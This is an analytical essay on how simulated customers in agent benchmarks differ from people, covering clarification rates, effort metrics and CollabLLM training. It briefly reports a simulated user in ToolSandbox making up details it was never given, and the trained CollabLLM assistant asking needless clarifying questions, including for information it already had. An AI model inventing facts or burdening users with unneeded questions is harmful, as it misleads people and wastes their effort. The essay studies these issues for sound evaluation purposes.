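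The case is weaker evidence about style than the turn counts suggest. The paper says that the person revealed information only when prompted, but GPT-4o also gave its name and ZIP code only when the agent asked. By that point both had supplied the same identifying details, and the authentication error accounts for some of the person's extra turns. The printed extracts differ much more in wording than in what the customer disclosed.

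The information score in the User-Sim Index, which the paper links to least collaborative effort, uses only the customer's turns. One of its indicators is words per turn, which can stay the same even when joint effort changes a lot. Suppose a customer always writes seven words a turn. If one agent replies in 20 words and settles the matter in three exchanges, the two of them use 81 words. If another replies in 120 words and takes eight exchanges, they use 1,016. Davies's advice to count each side's effort separately applies here, but the evaluator has to count both sides.

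The theory also does not imply that customers should write short messages. Clark and Brennan say that people try to do more within a turn when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, which would favour GPT-4o's fuller messages. They also say that typing takes more effort than speaking, which would favour the person's fragments. Which consideration matters more depends on how quickly the agent replies and how quickly the customer types. The index does not address this question because its target is whatever people did. That is reasonable for a test of resemblance, but it measures how much customers write and when, which is narrower than least collaborative effort.

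### Doubt that comes from a brief

When the kettle customer asks "So Monday?", she wants to be sure which day the parcel will come. A simulated customer's doubt may have a different source. τ-bench's standard prompt, which Shim and colleagues reprint, instructs the model to say it doesn't remember an order number if its brief doesn't include one. GPT-4o made its remark about the missing order number because of this instruction, not because it had forgotten anything.

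Scripts of this kind are still in use. In *τ^τ-Bench* (September 2026), a later benchmark in the series that Yao and colleagues began, the simulated customer must treat anything missing from its scenario as unknown and wait for the agent to ask before giving details. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the simulated user has a list of facts that it "must only reveal if the assistant explicitly asks". This is a fair way to test whether an assistant asks for what it needs. But the designers decide how much there is to ask about, so the number of questions is weak evidence of how much a person would have explained in the first message.

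Simulated users can also lack information and express no doubt. *ToolSandbox* (2024) describes one that was told only to have a reminder postponed until 5 pm the next day. When the agent asked for more about the reminder, the simulated user made up its contents. *ToolSandbox* added a list of what the user should and shouldn't know to the simulator's prompt, because such inventions were much more frequent without it.

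Instructions can easily change these rates. For example, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a lifelike persona on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to express uncertainty and ask clarifying questions, among other things.

| Share of customer turns | People | Standard prompt | Lifelike prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the agent meant | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
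| Expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |

Under the index's formula, the score for asking what the agent meant would rise from 0 to about 89, and the score for expressing uncertainty would fall from about 92 to 63. The simulated customer was given the same facts about each task under both prompts, so a difference in what it knew did not cause either change. The paper's word counts therefore cannot establish its claim that simulators "lack genuine uncertainty."

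A simulated customer can still have a reason to ask for clarification. It can't see the agent's policy or the shop's database, and the agent can write a reply that would confuse any reader. To tell whether a question has such a reason, an evaluator has to read the message before it.

### Equal rates on different occasions

Suppose agents send 100 messages, of which 20 are unclear. People ask what the agent meant after 18 of the unclear messages and two of the clear ones. Simulator A asks after every unclear message and no others. Simulator B asks after 20 messages chosen at random, on average four unclear and 16 clear.

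| Customer | Asks after unclear messages | Asks after clear messages | Overall rate | Score for this indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 20% | – |
| Simulator A | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20% | 100 |
| Simulator B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20% | 100 |

The index would give both simulators full marks for this indicator. However, Simulator B would not ask for clarification after 16 of an agent's 20 unclear messages, and it would ask needless questions of an agent that writes clearly. Subtracting the clarification rate after clear messages from the rate after unclear ones separates the two simulators. The difference is 87.5 percentage points for people, 100 for Simulator A and 0 for Simulator B.

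Supporters of the index can answer that comparing distributions of behaviour doesn't depend on any claim about what a simulator feels or knows. The agent under test sees only text, so if a simulator sends the messages people would send, at the same points, the agent faces the same test whether or not anyone is puzzled or in a hurry. Similarly, one can score what a reader can get from a model's reply without deciding whether the model meant it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also present their counts only as indicators.

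This is a good answer to the complaint that simulated customers have no needs or doubts of their own. It doesn't justify relying on averages, because the agent has to respond to each of the customer's messages in order. To give the agent the same test that people would, the simulator has to match what people do next at a given point in the conversation, and Simulator B fails to do this despite its perfect score.

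Researchers could test whether the simulator asks, objects or gives way where people do by adapting the method that Shaikh and colleagues used on assistants in 2023. At many points in a conversation, the simulator would write the person's next message instead of the assistant's. Since people often disagree about when to ask, the evaluator should also have several people continue the same conversation and use their agreement with one another as the standard.

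Clarification requests may be too rare for existing data to support such comparisons. At the human rate on the 50 tasks above, three people doing each task in eight turns would have made about ten requests in total, too few to compare reliably between clear and unclear messages. Researchers could get more requests by making some of the agent's messages unclear on purpose. Meshi and Goldman did something similar in *ConvApparel*, where people shopped for clothes with either a helpful agent or a deliberately unhelpful one. An evaluator can check whether simulated shoppers change their behaviour between the two agents as much as people do.

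Shim and colleagues built this kind of dependence into their simulator. Their impatient customer becomes more likely to lose its temper each time the agent reports a failure, or has all the information it needs but still hasn't finished. After an outburst, the customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation. This is closer to a reaction than a fixed share of angry turns would be. But the designers chose the triggers, so finding that the simulated customer gets angry after failures only confirms that the software works. Testing whether it gets angry as often as people do, and stays angry as long, requires data from people.

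### People who are also playing a part

Those people may also be playing a role. The person who wrote "I am not sure" about the air purifier was a paid participant with a written task. A real buyer could have looked for the confirmation email. The participant may have been unsure because the brief left out the information, much as happened with GPT-4o.

Participants did have to type, read and pay attention to the agent's replies, though. The human data are therefore better evidence about the effort of using an agent than about how strongly customers want something, what they already know, or when they would give up. Even the effort differed somewhat from what a shop's customers would face, because the chat page also displayed traces of the agent's reasoning and tool use. Some participants found the replies wordy as a result. Reading the traces took time and may have affected how much participants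 wrote back.

A participant who chooses her task can have something closer to a real need. Suh and colleagues let their 283 participants pick what to write from a list, so that they could choose something familiar. The participants also answered questions before they started, such as who the audience was. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used a similar arrangement with 201 people, but told them to share their notes gradually rather than paste them all in at once. *τ^τ-Bench* gives its simulated customers much the same instruction. If an evaluator used the *CollabLLM* participants as the standard for how gradually users disclose what they want, she would partly be measuring how well they followed directions.

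Logs of real use, such as WildChat, involve no role-play, but they don't record what the users wanted, so researchers have to infer it from the conversation. Suh and colleagues had a model do this. In role-play, the evaluator knows the goal, but it isn't the person's own. Using both would at least show which differences between simulators and people appear in each.

### Training with a partner told to save effort

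The problem becomes more serious when developers use a simulated user's effort to train an assistant. Wu and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on writing documents, coding and mathematics. Their method, CollabLLM, judges a reply by what happens after it:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies at some point in a conversation.
2. For each reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. The software does this three times.
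3. A reward scores each continuation, and the software averages the scores.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the replies with higher averages.

Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a page describing the project, gives the reason for looking ahead, which is that a clarifying question can seem like a delay but lead to a better result. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that preference training misses this benefit. The reward is:

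reward = success at the task − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The token count covers what the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty per token. With λ at 0.0001, the setting for documents, a conversation of 2,500 tokens loses 0.25 and one of 2,000 loses 0.20. A model judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

This penalty comes closer to measuring joint effort than words per user turn does, because it includes what the assistant makes the user read. But it counts a token the user types the same as one she reads, while Clark and Brennan treat the effort of production and reception separately. A ten-token question that takes the user 60 tokens to answer adds as much to the penalty as 70 tokens of reading, though most people would find the typing harder. The penalty is also capped at 1. In coding and mathematics, where λ is 0.0005, it reaches that cap at 2,000 tokens, and further text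 doesn't increase it.

The simulated user has no effort to save, so Wu and colleagues tell it to act as though it did. Under the heading "Minimize Effort", they instruct it to make vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation. When the task is to write a document, they also give it the finished document it is supposed to want, so it starts by leaving out things it could have stated, which gives the assistant a reason to ask. They also instruct the judge to give the top interactivity mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. In simulated conversations about documents, the trained assistant's interactivity score doubled from 0.46 to 0.92, but with this simulated user and judge, that is weak evidence that people would find the assistant easier to work with.

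The study with people is better evidence. Participants spent 10.4 per cent less time with the trained assistant than with the original model, and 15.6 per cent less than with a version prompted to be proactive. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so counting turns could have missed much of this saving. Ratings improved less. Microsoft reports gains over the best alternative of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, on ten-point scales. One participant also complained that the assistant asked for information it already had, which added repair work that wouldn't have bothered a simulated user.

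Wu and colleagues also tested whether the assistant asked questions at the right time, using ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. For the clear questions, the rates below are the share that each model didn't answer directly.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 11.0 points |
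| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 25.2 points |

Ambiguity had a larger effect on whether CollabLLM asked for clarification than it had on the other models, so training did more than make it ask more often. But CollabLLM also asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the clear questions. An overall rate of asking would not show either fact. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much needless questions annoy users.

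Training an assistant with a role-playing model doesn't always help the people who use it, as Suh and colleagues found with their plain role-player. Their assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with that same role-player, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with SFTUser. A collaboration score therefore depends heavily on which simulated user the assistant talks to. CollabLLM may have done better with people because its reward included task success and length, or because it started from a different model, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

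Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers have people repeat a smaller set of the simulated tests, covering each domain and including both easy and hard tasks, then check whether the agents still rank in the same order. If the claim is about effort, developers should also record how long people spend typing, reading and correcting mistakes, because the simulated conversations can't provide those times.
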